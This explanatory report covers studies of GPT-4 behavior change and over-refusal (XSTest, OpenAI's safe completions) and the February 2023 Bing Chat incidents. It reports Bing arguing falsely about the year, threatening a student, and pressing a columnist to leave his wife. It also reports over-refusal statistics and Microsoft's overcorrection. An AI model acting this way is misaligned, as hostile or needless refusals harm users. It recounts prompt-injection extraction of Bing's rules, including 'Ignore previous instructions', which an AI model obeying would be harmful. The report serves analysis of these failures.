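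Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. The choice of numbers may explain much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than half of the composite numbers are even, and a model can tell from the last digit that those are composite.

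Another test in the study supports the distinction more clearly. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) When they told the model to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version had largely stopped writing out the steps, but nothing in these figures suggests it had become worse at answering without them.

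Distinguishing a change in behavior from a loss of capability does not help users much. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the first can break a product as thoroughly as the second. In slides from October 2023, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, agreed that the question of decline was too simple. He told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

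The objection does not affect the results on sensitive questions, because refusal is a behavior and OpenAI wanted to change it. But the distinction between capability and behavior helps explain jailbreaks. The June version of GPT-4 answered 5% of the questions when Chen and colleagues asked them plainly and 31% when they added the jailbreak, so it could still answer many of the questions it normally refused.

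### Measuring needless refusals

A model should have declined all of Chen and colleagues' sensitive questions, so one that refused everything would have scored perfectly. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested for the opposite error, refusing safe requests, with 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also included 200 unsafe prompts as a contrast, often made by changing only a few words of a safe one, so that "kill a Python process", a routine task for a programmer, became "kill a person". The team tested GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and a small model from Mistral AI, and three of its members judged the answers by hand.

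| Model | Safe prompts refused fully | Safe prompts refused partly | Unsafe prompts refused fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With the safety prompt, the Mistral model refused far more unsafe requests, but also about twelve times as many safe ones. Llama 2's original system prompt raised its refusal rate for unsafe requests by only two percentage points and nearly tripled its refusals of safe ones. Meta's developers removed that prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism appeared. GPT-4 refused the same share of unsafe requests as Llama 2 did without a system prompt, but fewer than half as many safe ones. A model that distinguishes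 better between safe and unsafe requests can therefore be just as strict with unsafe ones while refusing fewer safe ones.

GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those were requests for private information about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues thought OpenAI might reasonably accept such mistaken refusals in exchange for strict protection of real people.

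They attributed needless refusals mainly to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word such as "killing" and ignores its meaning in the sentence. If the word appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, the model could have learned to refuse whenever it saw it. They could not confirm this because the developers had not published their training data. It fits GPT-4's relatively good result, however, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on pairs of similar allowed and disallowed requests. (The 6.4% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 refused ordinary users, because Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that a model might misread.)

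OpenAI later used the safe prompts from XSTest in its own evaluations. The *GPT-4.5 system card* reports separate scores for how well models avoid unsafe answers and how well they comply with harmless requests.

### From refusals to safe completions

Until OpenAI changed its approach in 2025, it mostly trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) demonstrates the weakness of the earlier approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model refused the request that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full.

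Yuan and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, proposed judging the answer instead of the request. For GPT-5, the reward for an answer to a safety-related prompt was

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy and $h$ measures how helpful it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented scores, dangerous instructions might have $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might have $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to help as far as the policy allows. A refusal can also earn a higher score if it gives reasons and suggests a safe alternative.

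OpenAI rewrote the policy as well. The old policy required the model to refuse any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a request. Yuan and colleagues considered that appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 at its launch. The new policy restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may now describe car thieves' best-known methods in general terms but may not give detailed instructions. Some of the earlier needless refusals therefore probably followed a crude rule correctly, and better training under the old policy would not have removed them.

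To test the method, the team compared two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, one trained on refusals and the other on safe completions. The model trained on safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers when the user's intent was unclear and about as many when it was plainly harmless or malicious. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially to malicious requests, where its average score was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. That difference is partly due to the scoring, in which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one.

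In the matched comparison, however, the new model broke the policy slightly more often on malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues thought these extra failures were probably less serious. In a separate test on biological risks, they rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so safe completions may not account for the whole improvement.

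OpenAI's own models gave most of these grades, but the team also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts without showing them OpenAI's policy. In the matched comparison, the reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the other model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, the other model's 30% of the time, and the two tied otherwise.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers. The method is meant to add explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

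## What went wrong with Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's public release, and began admitting people from a waiting list the same day. Bing Chat invented facts as ChatGPT did, but it became notorious for quarreling with users, threatening some of them and telling one that it loved him.

### From the launch to the first limits

The first errors people noticed were factual. Dmitri Brereton checked Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that Bing had made up many of the figures in a comparison of two clothing companies, as Willison (2023) recounted in the post *Bing*.

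According to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an encyclopedia article, Kevin Liu announced on 8 February that he had obtained Bing Chat's hidden instructions, and Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did the same a day later. Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023) reported that Liu, who studied computer science at Stanford University, had posted screenshots in which the chatbot gave its name as Sydney. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot.

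Both students used prompt injection, which means writing a message that the model treats as an instruction from its developer. "Ignore previous instructions" was one wording that worked, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Von Hagen claimed to be a developer at OpenAI and asked for "the full Sydney document".

Bing Chat could search the web, so it could find what people had written about it. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica described the leak on 10 February and reported four days later that the chatbot produced wild replies when users showed it his article. When another user gave it a link to Willison's post, Bing answered that the post was fiction and that Willison had invented the conversations in it.

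On 12 February a Reddit user argued with Bing about the year. On 14 February von Hagen published a threatening reply that Bing had given him. That evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. His column and the transcript appeared on 16 February as *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Bing also compared Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*. By 17 February Microsoft had capped the length of conversations.

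Most of these exchanges survive as screenshots that users chose to post, so they don't show how often Bing behaved this way. They are also hard to check. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, found that copying other people's prompts never seemed to give the same result. Willison wondered whether the argument over the year was a prank, but decided it was probably real because it resembled so many other reports. Roose's conversation is the best documented because The New York Times published all of it.

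### The argument over the year

Reddit user Curious_Evolver asked Bing where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the current date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023.

When the user pointed out that 2022 could not be in the future if the year was 2023, Bing retracted its correct statement about the year. It now said that the year was 2022 and the film was ten months away. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. After the user politely disagreed a few more times, Bing accused the user of wasting its time. It ended by offering three choices: apologize, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Buttons under the message let the user select either of the first two.

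The user asked an ordinary search question, stayed civil, and wasn't trying to provoke the chatbot. In the terms of OpenAI's feedback contest, this was a failure in real-world, non-adversarial conditions. The false date alone would have been a routine error, like the ones ChatGPT made. But the chatbot kept defending its earlier replies, so correcting it made things worse.

### The reply to Marvin von Hagen

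Von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more to it than not harming him. Bing searched for his name and found his posts about the leaked instructions. It called him a potential threat and said that "my rules are more important than not harming you", but that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report him to the authorities, which it could not do because the leaked instructions limited its actions to the chat box.

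The question itself probably explains Bing's answer, at least in part. Von Hagen had presented a choice between his safety and the chatbot's rules, and Bing's answer adopted that choice in nearly the same words. The search results then supplied a reason for hostility. The length of the conversation does not explain the answer, because the exchange, as Willison quotes it, consists of one question and one answer.

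When Thompson asked about von Hagen in a more neutral way, Bing found the same posts but said that they did not bother it and that von Hagen seemed friendly and intelligent. This suggests that the search results alone did not make Bing hostile, although the comparison is not controlled, because Microsoft was changing the service daily and answers varied anyway.

### Kevin Roose's two hours

Roose sent 61 messages. For the first 14, Bing was cheerful and mostly followed its instructions. It declined to show him its rules, but when he guessed its code name, it confirmed the guess by asking how he knew.

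In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. Bing first answered that it was just a chat mode and might not have a shadow self. Roose asked it to try anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible. Bing then listed many wishes, including to break its rules and to be alive. Over the next hour Roose pressed for more, and Bing alternated between complying and asking him to stop.

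In reply to Roose's 44th message, Bing said that it was really Sydney and was in love with him. Roose answered that he was happily married, then tried to talk about films and programming languages. Bing returned to the subject of love each time and told him that he did not love his wife. Of its last 21 replies, 16 ended with the same three questions, asking whether he believed it, trusted it and liked it. The longest interruption came when he asked for help buying a rake. Bing searched the web and gave sensible advice about handles and tines, but two messages later it was asking for his love again.

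Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. The first part of the conversation therefore resembles a jailbreak, and he insisted that a question was only hypothetical, which is a common way to get around a refusal. But his pushing does not explain the last quarter of the conversation, when he was trying to make the chatbot stop.

The conversation also showed the limits of filtering. Three times, Bing began to write about subjects such as making a deadly virus or obtaining nuclear codes, and a safety filter deleted the answer. But the filter let through a list of destructive acts much like one it had just deleted, and it left up the messages urging a man to leave his wife. A classifier that checks single messages for dangerous content can easily miss harm that comes from tone and repetition.

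### Why a long conversation drifts

Bing's replies depended on the four inputs described earlier: the system prompt $m$, the conversation $h_t$ before message number $t$, any search results $s_t$ and the user's message $u_t$. The model draws its reply $y_t$ from the distribution

$$y_t \sim p(y \mid m, h_t, s_t, u_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, u_t, y_t)$$

In the second expression, both the message and the reply become part of the conversation that the model receives next time. The model itself doesn't change during a chat, but the text it receives grows, and the model writes more and more of that text. In the argument over the year, the model's input soon contained several of its own replies stating that the year was 2022. In the text that a model learns from, people who have repeated a claim several times usually repeat it again, and arguments usually continue.

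The AI Incident Database compares this to improvised theater, where actors accept a partner's premise and build on it. Roose's premise was that the machine had a secret dark side, and the model built on that. Liu told Edwards that a person has many cues for staying consistent, while the model has "nothing but the text you give it" (*AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*, 2023).

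A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to turn hostile and more time for one hostile reply to lead to others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a hostile reply after a friendly one. The chance of at least one hostile reply is then about 10% in a conversation of five exchanges and 70% in one of sixty exchanges. If each hostile reply also gives the next a 90% chance of being hostile, an outburst will last ten replies on average. Without that feedback, it would nearly always be a single reply.

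The developer's instructions also make up a smaller share of the input as the chat grows. The table shows this with invented counts of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), assuming that each finished exchange adds 250 tokens and that the product never drops older exchanges.

| Exchange | System prompt | Earlier conversation | New message and search results | System prompt's share |
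|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 44 | 1,000 | 10,750 | 1,000 | 8% |

The system prompt may have kept its influence even as its share of the input shrank, because a model does not weigh its input by length. One short instruction can decide how it treats a long document. When Roose asked for a rake near the end, the share must have been close to its lowest, but Bing still ran a search as its instructions required. Thompson thought the most recent answer counted for much more than the older ones. After he triggered a search, the next replies tended to return to the ordinary Bing persona.

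Willison suggested a more drastic version of the same idea, that the rules had scrolled out of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Roose's transcript gives some reason to doubt this. When Bing declared its love, it denied being a system that gives "informative, visual, logical and actionable responses", a phrase from the leaked instructions that had not come up earlier in the conversation. The model may have memorized the phrase in training, but more likely the instructions were still in the context window and it was contradicting them.

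### Three explanations

Microsoft gave its explanation on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". According to Microsoft, a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Microsoft thought most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

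Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that, according to a spokesperson, 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. For a search engine, the other 10% is still many conversations. Out of every 100,000, 10,000 would reach 15 messages, though only some of those would go wrong.

Microsoft's account fits Roose's conversation best. It fits the argument over the year less well, because Bing was already complaining about wasted time at the eighth message that Willison quotes or describes (he gave only highlights, so the true number may be higher). It does not fit von Hagen's single question at all. The idea that Bing mirrored the user's tone also fits the argument over the year only loosely, because Curious_Evolver was much more polite than Bing. The model may have been matching its own earlier replies as much as the user's messages.

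Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, gave a more specific account on Twitter. The input to a chat model marks which lines came from the user and which from the chatbot. Parakhin said Bing had a problem with this tagging, so in long conversations the model mixed up the user's messages with its own. It then continued whatever pattern it found, and might predict the user's next message instead of replying.

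Some of Roose's transcript reads as if Bing had confused itself with the user. When he asked whether Bing was "love-bombing" him (showering him with affection to manipulate him) and whether it had an ulterior motive, Bing accused him of "love-learning" and asked whether *he* had an ulterior motive. When he asked what programming languages it knew, it began its reply by repeating the question. But a model can copy a user's phrasing without mistaking who is speaking, and Bing's reply to von Hagen shows no such confusion.

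Neither Microsoft nor Parakhin explained why ChatGPT had not behaved the same way. ChatGPT also generated each reply from the conversation so far and had many more users, but in ten weeks it had produced nothing like Bing's outbursts. On 15 February, Willison guessed that the difference came from how the two companies had shaped their chatbots' behavior. OpenAI had used RLHF, the training on human rankings described earlier, while the leaked document suggested to him that Microsoft had relied on written instructions to a newer model.

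Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued for the same conclusion at more length in an online comment. He noted that Parakhin wrote about accuracy, security and loopholes but hardly ever about reinforcement learning. On 1 March Parakhin described a new set of chat modes as using "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this to mean that some of Bing's models had only been fine-tuned on examples, and that Microsoft might not have used RLHF before then. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had wanted the model to have more training, and Branwen later considered this further proof.

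This remains an inference, because Microsoft has not published how it trained the February model, and Parakhin's phrase can also describe several models that had all received some RLHF. Bing also differed from ChatGPT in its search results, its persona and its underlying model. Branwen was partly wrong about the model. He passed on an anonymous claim that it was not GPT-4, and thought it might be a version of GPT-3 with extra training. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4. The mistake barely weakens his main argument, since he had also written that a GPT-4 model was less likely to have gone through RLHF. Bing Chat came out 35 days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so Microsoft may well have launched with a less finished version.

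Missing or limited RLHF best explains why Bing Chat behaved differently from ChatGPT, but it has the least direct evidence of the three explanations. It is compatible with the other two. Weak training could explain why the model started outbursts so readily, and conditioning on the transcript explains how they continued.

### What the leaked instructions covered

Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the instructions Liu had obtained were genuine. It told Tom Warren of The Verge, for his article *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*, that they were part of "an evolving list of controls". Parakhin implied that the leaks were incomplete, saying the real prompt would have some "few-shots", meaning sample conversations for the model to imitate. The leaked text could be both genuine and incomplete. Several people extracted nearly the same text by different methods, which would be unlikely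 if the model had invented it, but none of them could tell what the model had left out.

Microsoft had already written rules about tone in the leaked text. Responses should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and should avoid being "vague, controversial or off-topic". The model broke the rule about being positive when it told a user that he had not been a good user, and the rule about staying on topic when it declared its love to a user who had asked about programming languages.

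The rules also required Bing to be both creative and grounded in facts. Parakhin said that his team could make the chatbot very creative or very factual, but found it extremely hard to do both. Willison half-seriously blamed the chatbot's behavior on the line about being entertaining.

One rule may have permitted the speech about the shadow self. If users tried to manipulate Sydney by such means as "testing, acting", the rule required the model to perform the task with a short disclaimer, provided the response was not harmful. Bing did add a disclaimer before it listed its supposed wishes, asking Roose to remember that this was only an experiment and not its real self.

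The text had no rules for users who dispute a fact, for questions about the chatbot's feelings, or for conversations that go on too long. Microsoft later added instructions on some of these subjects. The version von Hagen published also lacked the current date, though it included a warning that the model's knowledge stopped in 2021.

The last line told the model to refuse if users asked to see or change its rules, because the rules were "confidential and permanent". Bing repeated the phrase to von Hagen, Roose and Thompson, although by then anyone could read the rules online and Microsoft was revising them. In its reply to von Hagen, Bing also summarized several of the rules. The line was meant to stop users from tampering, but it may have contributed to Bing defending its rules against a person it had identified as their enemy.

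### Warnings before the launch

A user in India complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out and 76 days before the launch of the new Bing. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) gives the title of the post as "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". In the exchange the user posted, the chatbot called the user irrelevant and doomed, and said that reporting it would be useless because nobody would listen.

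Microsoft had been testing versions of Sydney in India since late 2020. Parakhin said the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The forum post contradicts that, but a single complaint among so many conversations is easy to miss, and it is not known whether anyone on the Bing team read it. It is also uncertain which model the user was talking to, since the early versions of Sydney used older models.

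OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft a more direct warning. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early in 2023 to integrate its technology more slowly. OpenAI had warned against releasing a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 without further training, and said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Some Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Others thought Bing could benefit from what OpenAI had learned from the public's use of ChatGPT.

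Microsoft and OpenAI began red teaming GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, and a team of specialists later attacked Bing Chat itself over many rounds. Microsoft also simulated conversations in which a program played the user, working from templates designed to draw out harmful content, and had GPT-4 label the results. Microsoft named measures for jailbreaks, harmful content and claims that the sources did not support, but none for hostility or for a change of tone over a long chat.

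Parakhin said that his team had focused on accuracy, security and the usual concerns of responsible AI. The drift in long conversations surprised them, he said, because most people stopped after one to three turns. The team had also tested the chatbot by having it attack itself, but he said it was a poor substitute for real users because it was less creative and "very nice by default".

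## How Microsoft restricted Bing Chat and then loosened the limits

Microsoft launched Bing Chat with no limit on conversation length, as Endicott noted in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023). On 17 February 2023, a day after The New York Times published Roose's transcript, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing told the user to start a new topic, and the model no longer received the earlier conversation. Over the next few months, Microsoft also revised Bing's system prompt, blocked some topics and let users choose among three versions of the chatbot. By June it had raised the session limit to 30 turns.

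### Why Microsoft started with a cap

A cap on session length limits how long a hostile reply can influence later ones. Clearing the conversation removes Bing's earlier replies, so the next session starts with only the system prompt and the user's new message.

Suppose again that a chatbot has a 2% chance of turning hostile after a friendly reply and a 90% chance of staying hostile after a hostile one. In a conversation of 60 exchanges, it would give about nine hostile replies on average. Clearing the conversation after every fifth exchange would reduce that to about three. The cap shortens outbursts but doesn't change the model, which is just as likely to start one.

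A cap was also quick to impose because it required no retraining. A Twitter user called a forced restart after 10 to 15 messages "a fix of a sort". Parakhin, the executive who had blamed mislabeled messages for Bing's confusion, replied that it was "not the best way—just the fastest". He was probably defending a looser limit that came shortly before the cap of 5, since the exchange refers to 10 to 15 messages.

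Parakhin also described a slower remedy, which was to have Bing detect when users changed the subject. He said the main problem was that the model continued the previous conversation after such a change. Detection would take an additional call to the model, and the extra calls would use server capacity and lengthen the wait for people on the waiting list. A low cap on conversation length therefore let Microsoft admit more users with the same computers. But detection would not have helped with the argument over the year, because the user never changed the subject.

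The daily limit did even less to curb long conversations, because each session started afresh. Microsoft gave no separate reason for it. In March, Parakhin said people would run out of turns only if they were "scraping or something" (collecting Bing's answers automatically). This suggests the limit mainly restricted heavy users.

### How many conversations the cap cut short

Microsoft said in its announcement that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure makes the cap seem milder than it was, because a 5-turn session contains only 10 messages, even counting both the user's and Bing's.

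A Microsoft spokesperson had said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% must have gone beyond five turns, even if Microsoft counted Bing's replies as messages, so the five-turn cap would have cut short at least one conversation in ten, and probably more.

Microsoft had reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions, and the new cap ended sessions after five. Roose's conversation would have ended ten messages before he brought up the shadow self. The cap would probably have ended the argument over the year before Bing complained about wasted time, though perhaps not before it gave the wrong year. It would not have prevented Bing's threat to von Hagen, which came in reply to a single question.

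### What users lost

The cap also ended conversations in which nothing had gone wrong. Someone planning a family trip might spend several turns giving Bing the dates, budget and children's ages, then have to repeat it all in a new session. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) described the restricted chatbot as useless for coding and text formatting. That is an exaggeration, since some of these tasks take only one or two turns, but others need many rounds of correction.

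Users complained loudly on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Many called the chatbot useless, and some believed it had been sentient and that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. Ars Technica and Futurism both used that word in headlines. Futurism considered the restrictions unsurprising, because a search tool that talks about harming people is bad for business. It added that Bing still gave unreliable information, which would probably be harder to fix.

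The disagreement was partly about what Bing Chat was for. Two days before the cap, Microsoft had written that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use the company had not fully envisioned. Users who enjoyed Bing's odd personality and users it insulted were often having the same kind of long conversation, so a limit on length could not prevent the insults without also cutting off the conversations people enjoyed.

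Parakhin polled his Twitter followers about the limits. None of the 64 voters wanted to keep 5 and 50, four chose 6 and 60, and the rest wanted higher limits. He admitted that the sample was small but thought the sentiment was clear.

Microsoft loosened the cap four days after introducing it. In *The new Bing and Edge*, a post from 21 February, the Bing team acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back, raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and promised 100 a day soon. It attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. But a tester can hold a two-hour conversation as easily as a columnist can, so length alone does not explain why Microsoft missed the problem.

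### From 5 turns to 30

The table lists each limit by the date Microsoft or one of its executives announced or confirmed it. The last column compares the session cap with the 15-question session length at which Microsoft had reported problems.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Days since the first cap | Session cap as a share of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | 0 | 33% |
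| 21 February | 6 | 60 | 4 | 40% |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | 7 | 40% |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | 15 | 53% |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | 18 | 53% |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | 19 | 67% |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | 24 | 100% |
| 26 March | 20 (on trial) | 200 (on trial) | 37 | 133% |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | 104 | 200% |

Microsoft did not always publicize these changes. Its notes of 3 March still listed the limit as six turns per session, but Parakhin confirmed on 4 March that it was eight, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). On 6 March the limit fell back to six by mistake. Parakhin apologized the next day and mentioned a new daily limit of 120 turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023).

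The executives said little about how they decided that a higher limit was safe. Parakhin wrote that eight turns seemed to be "holding up fine". Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, cited "steady progress with quality of experience" when explaining the increase to ten, Digital Trends (2023) reported. Mehdi then announced 15 turns on 13 March, according to Neowin (2023). Less than four weeks after the first cap, Microsoft had returned to the length at which it had reported trouble.

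Microsoft then tested higher limits of 20 turns per session and 200 per day over a weekend. "We're testing 20/200 this weekend to see how things go," wrote Michael Schechter, who worked on Bing's growth, in a tweet quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns* (2023). Microsoft kept the new limits after the trial. The company did not say in any of these statements how often Bing had misbehaved at each conversation length.

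The last increase also reversed part of the original fix. In February, Microsoft had cleared each finished session to keep the model from getting confused. In June, according to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*, users could reopen and continue old conversations that had reached the previous limit. The new limit of 30 was still well below the 44 messages Roose had sent before Bing declared its love for him.

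The invented chatbot shows that raising the limit would have brought back most of the hostile replies if Microsoft had changed nothing else. With a cap of 5, it gave about three hostile replies in 60 exchanges. With a cap of 15 it would give about six, and with a cap of 30 nearly eight, almost as many as with no cap.

### Repairs to the input and the system prompt

The most direct fix was for the tagging problem that Parakhin had described. On 24 February he announced a new tagging system, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that the tags helped the model distinguish its own answers from users' messages and search results.

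Parakhin said the tags were a prerequisite for "Prompt v96", a new system prompt that would change Bing's tone and relax some constraints, and that this prompt was a prerequisite for longer sessions. Microsoft seems to have followed this plan, since it raised the limit to eight turns about a week later. Parakhin joked that the team had "iterated on prompts a lot", though the version number doesn't show how many drafts users saw.

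Microsoft also restricted what Bing would talk about. By 22 February, Bing was ending conversations when users mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney", according to a Bloomberg report carried in South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* (2023). A ban on a word is easy to impose but can block harmless questions, such as one about flights to Sydney if the system can't tell the city from Bing's code name.

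Microsoft also reportedly added two rules to the system prompt, which required the chatbot to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Neither rule appeared in the leaked February instructions.

The rule about disagreement would have spared Curious_Evolver the insults, but Bing would still have given a false answer, then ended the conversation when the user correctly disputed the year. The rule also makes Bing less useful to someone who politely corrects it, because the conversation ends before the model can accept the correction.

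Critics thought Microsoft had overcorrected. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good*, Bing now seemed to avoid anything contentious. Microsoft partly agreed. In its notes of 3 March, it reported improving behaviors that had "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial", and promised more engaging replies. It did not explain how it had made the improvement. The wording covers both the hostility of February and the excessive restrictions that followed, so it is unclear how much of the update addressed each.

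The same update added a counter below each reply showing how many turns remained, so users could save what they needed before Bing cleared the session.

### Precise, Balanced and Creative

In March Microsoft let users choose the balance between creativity and accuracy instead of seeking a single compromise for everyone. Precise mode gave shorter answers that kept closer to search results, Creative mode gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced mode fell in between.

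Users had suggested a control for temperature, a number that sets how random a model's choice of words is. Parakhin said the new selector was not exactly that. The modes differed in several ways, including their system prompts and how Microsoft had fine-tuned their models. On 1 March he said that 90% of users should have the selector and that the remaining 10%, a control group, would start to receive it that day. Microsoft could compare users with and without the modes, but it published no results.

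The modes continued to diverge. According to Microsoft's mid-March *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023), the company was testing faster, shorter answers in Balanced mode and had increased the amount of text the model could process in Creative mode, partly to support longer conversations. From then on, reports of good or bad behavior by Bing were hard to interpret unless users said which mode they had used.

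To reduce factual errors, Microsoft also planned to send the model four times as much search data when users wanted direct facts, such as figures from a financial report, according to its February post on the first week of testing. More source text gives the model a better chance of finding the right number, although the model can still misread or ignore that text.

### How Microsoft measured harmful replies

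With so many changes in progress, Microsoft needed a way to find out whether a new prompt or a longer session made Bing worse. In its April 2023 document on responsible AI, Microsoft explained how it measured harmful content:

1. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead Bing to produce various types of harmful content.
2. A program used the templates to play the part of a user and held simulated conversations with Bing.
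3. The team took guidelines that expert linguists normally use to label text and adapted them for GPT-4. It compared GPT-4's labels with those of people and revised the guidelines until there was "significant agreement".
4. GPT-4 then labeled the simulated conversations on a large scale.
5. From these labels, the team calculated a metric of how well Bing avoided harmful content.
6. The team updated the tests whenever the product or its safeguards changed, and added new harms as users and testers found them.

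Microsoft did not publish the formula for its metric. In its simplest form, such a metric is the share of conversations labeled harmful:

$$\hat d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulated conversations, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if GPT-4 labels conversation $i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. A team can compute the share $\hat d$ before and after a change, such as raising the cap from 10 to 15, and keep the change only if $\hat d$ does not rise.

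The third step matters most, because errors in the labels can hide a real change. If 20 of 1,000 simulated conversations are harmful, a labeler that called every conversation harmless would still agree with people 98% of the time. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that a labeler can detect harm.

Now suppose GPT-4 misses a fifth of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 16 of the first group and about 10 of the second, so $\hat d$ would be 2.6% instead of the true 2%. If an update then halved the number of harmful conversations to 10, GPT-4 would flag about 18 in total. The true rate would have fallen by half, but the measured rate would have fallen by less than a third. (Templates designed to provoke harm should produce it more often than this, which would make the problem smaller.)

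The labeler, GPT-4, also powered Bing, the system it was checking. A model may overlook the same faults when it labels a conversation as when it takes part in one. Comparing its labels with human labels guards against this, but only for the kinds of conversation that people checked.

Microsoft described this method without giving any scores. It did not publish how many conversations it simulated, how long they were, how closely GPT-4 and the human labelers agreed, or what share of conversations was harmful. The only result it gave was a general one about another harm. Early evaluations indicated that claims unsupported by Bing's sources might be more common in calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices. Outsiders therefore could not learn whether Bing had improved between February and April.

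In the document, Microsoft called the problem with long chats "conversational drift". It named the turn limit as its remedy but said it was still evaluating other approaches. By then, it had already raised the limit to 20 turns.

### Sydney after the restrictions

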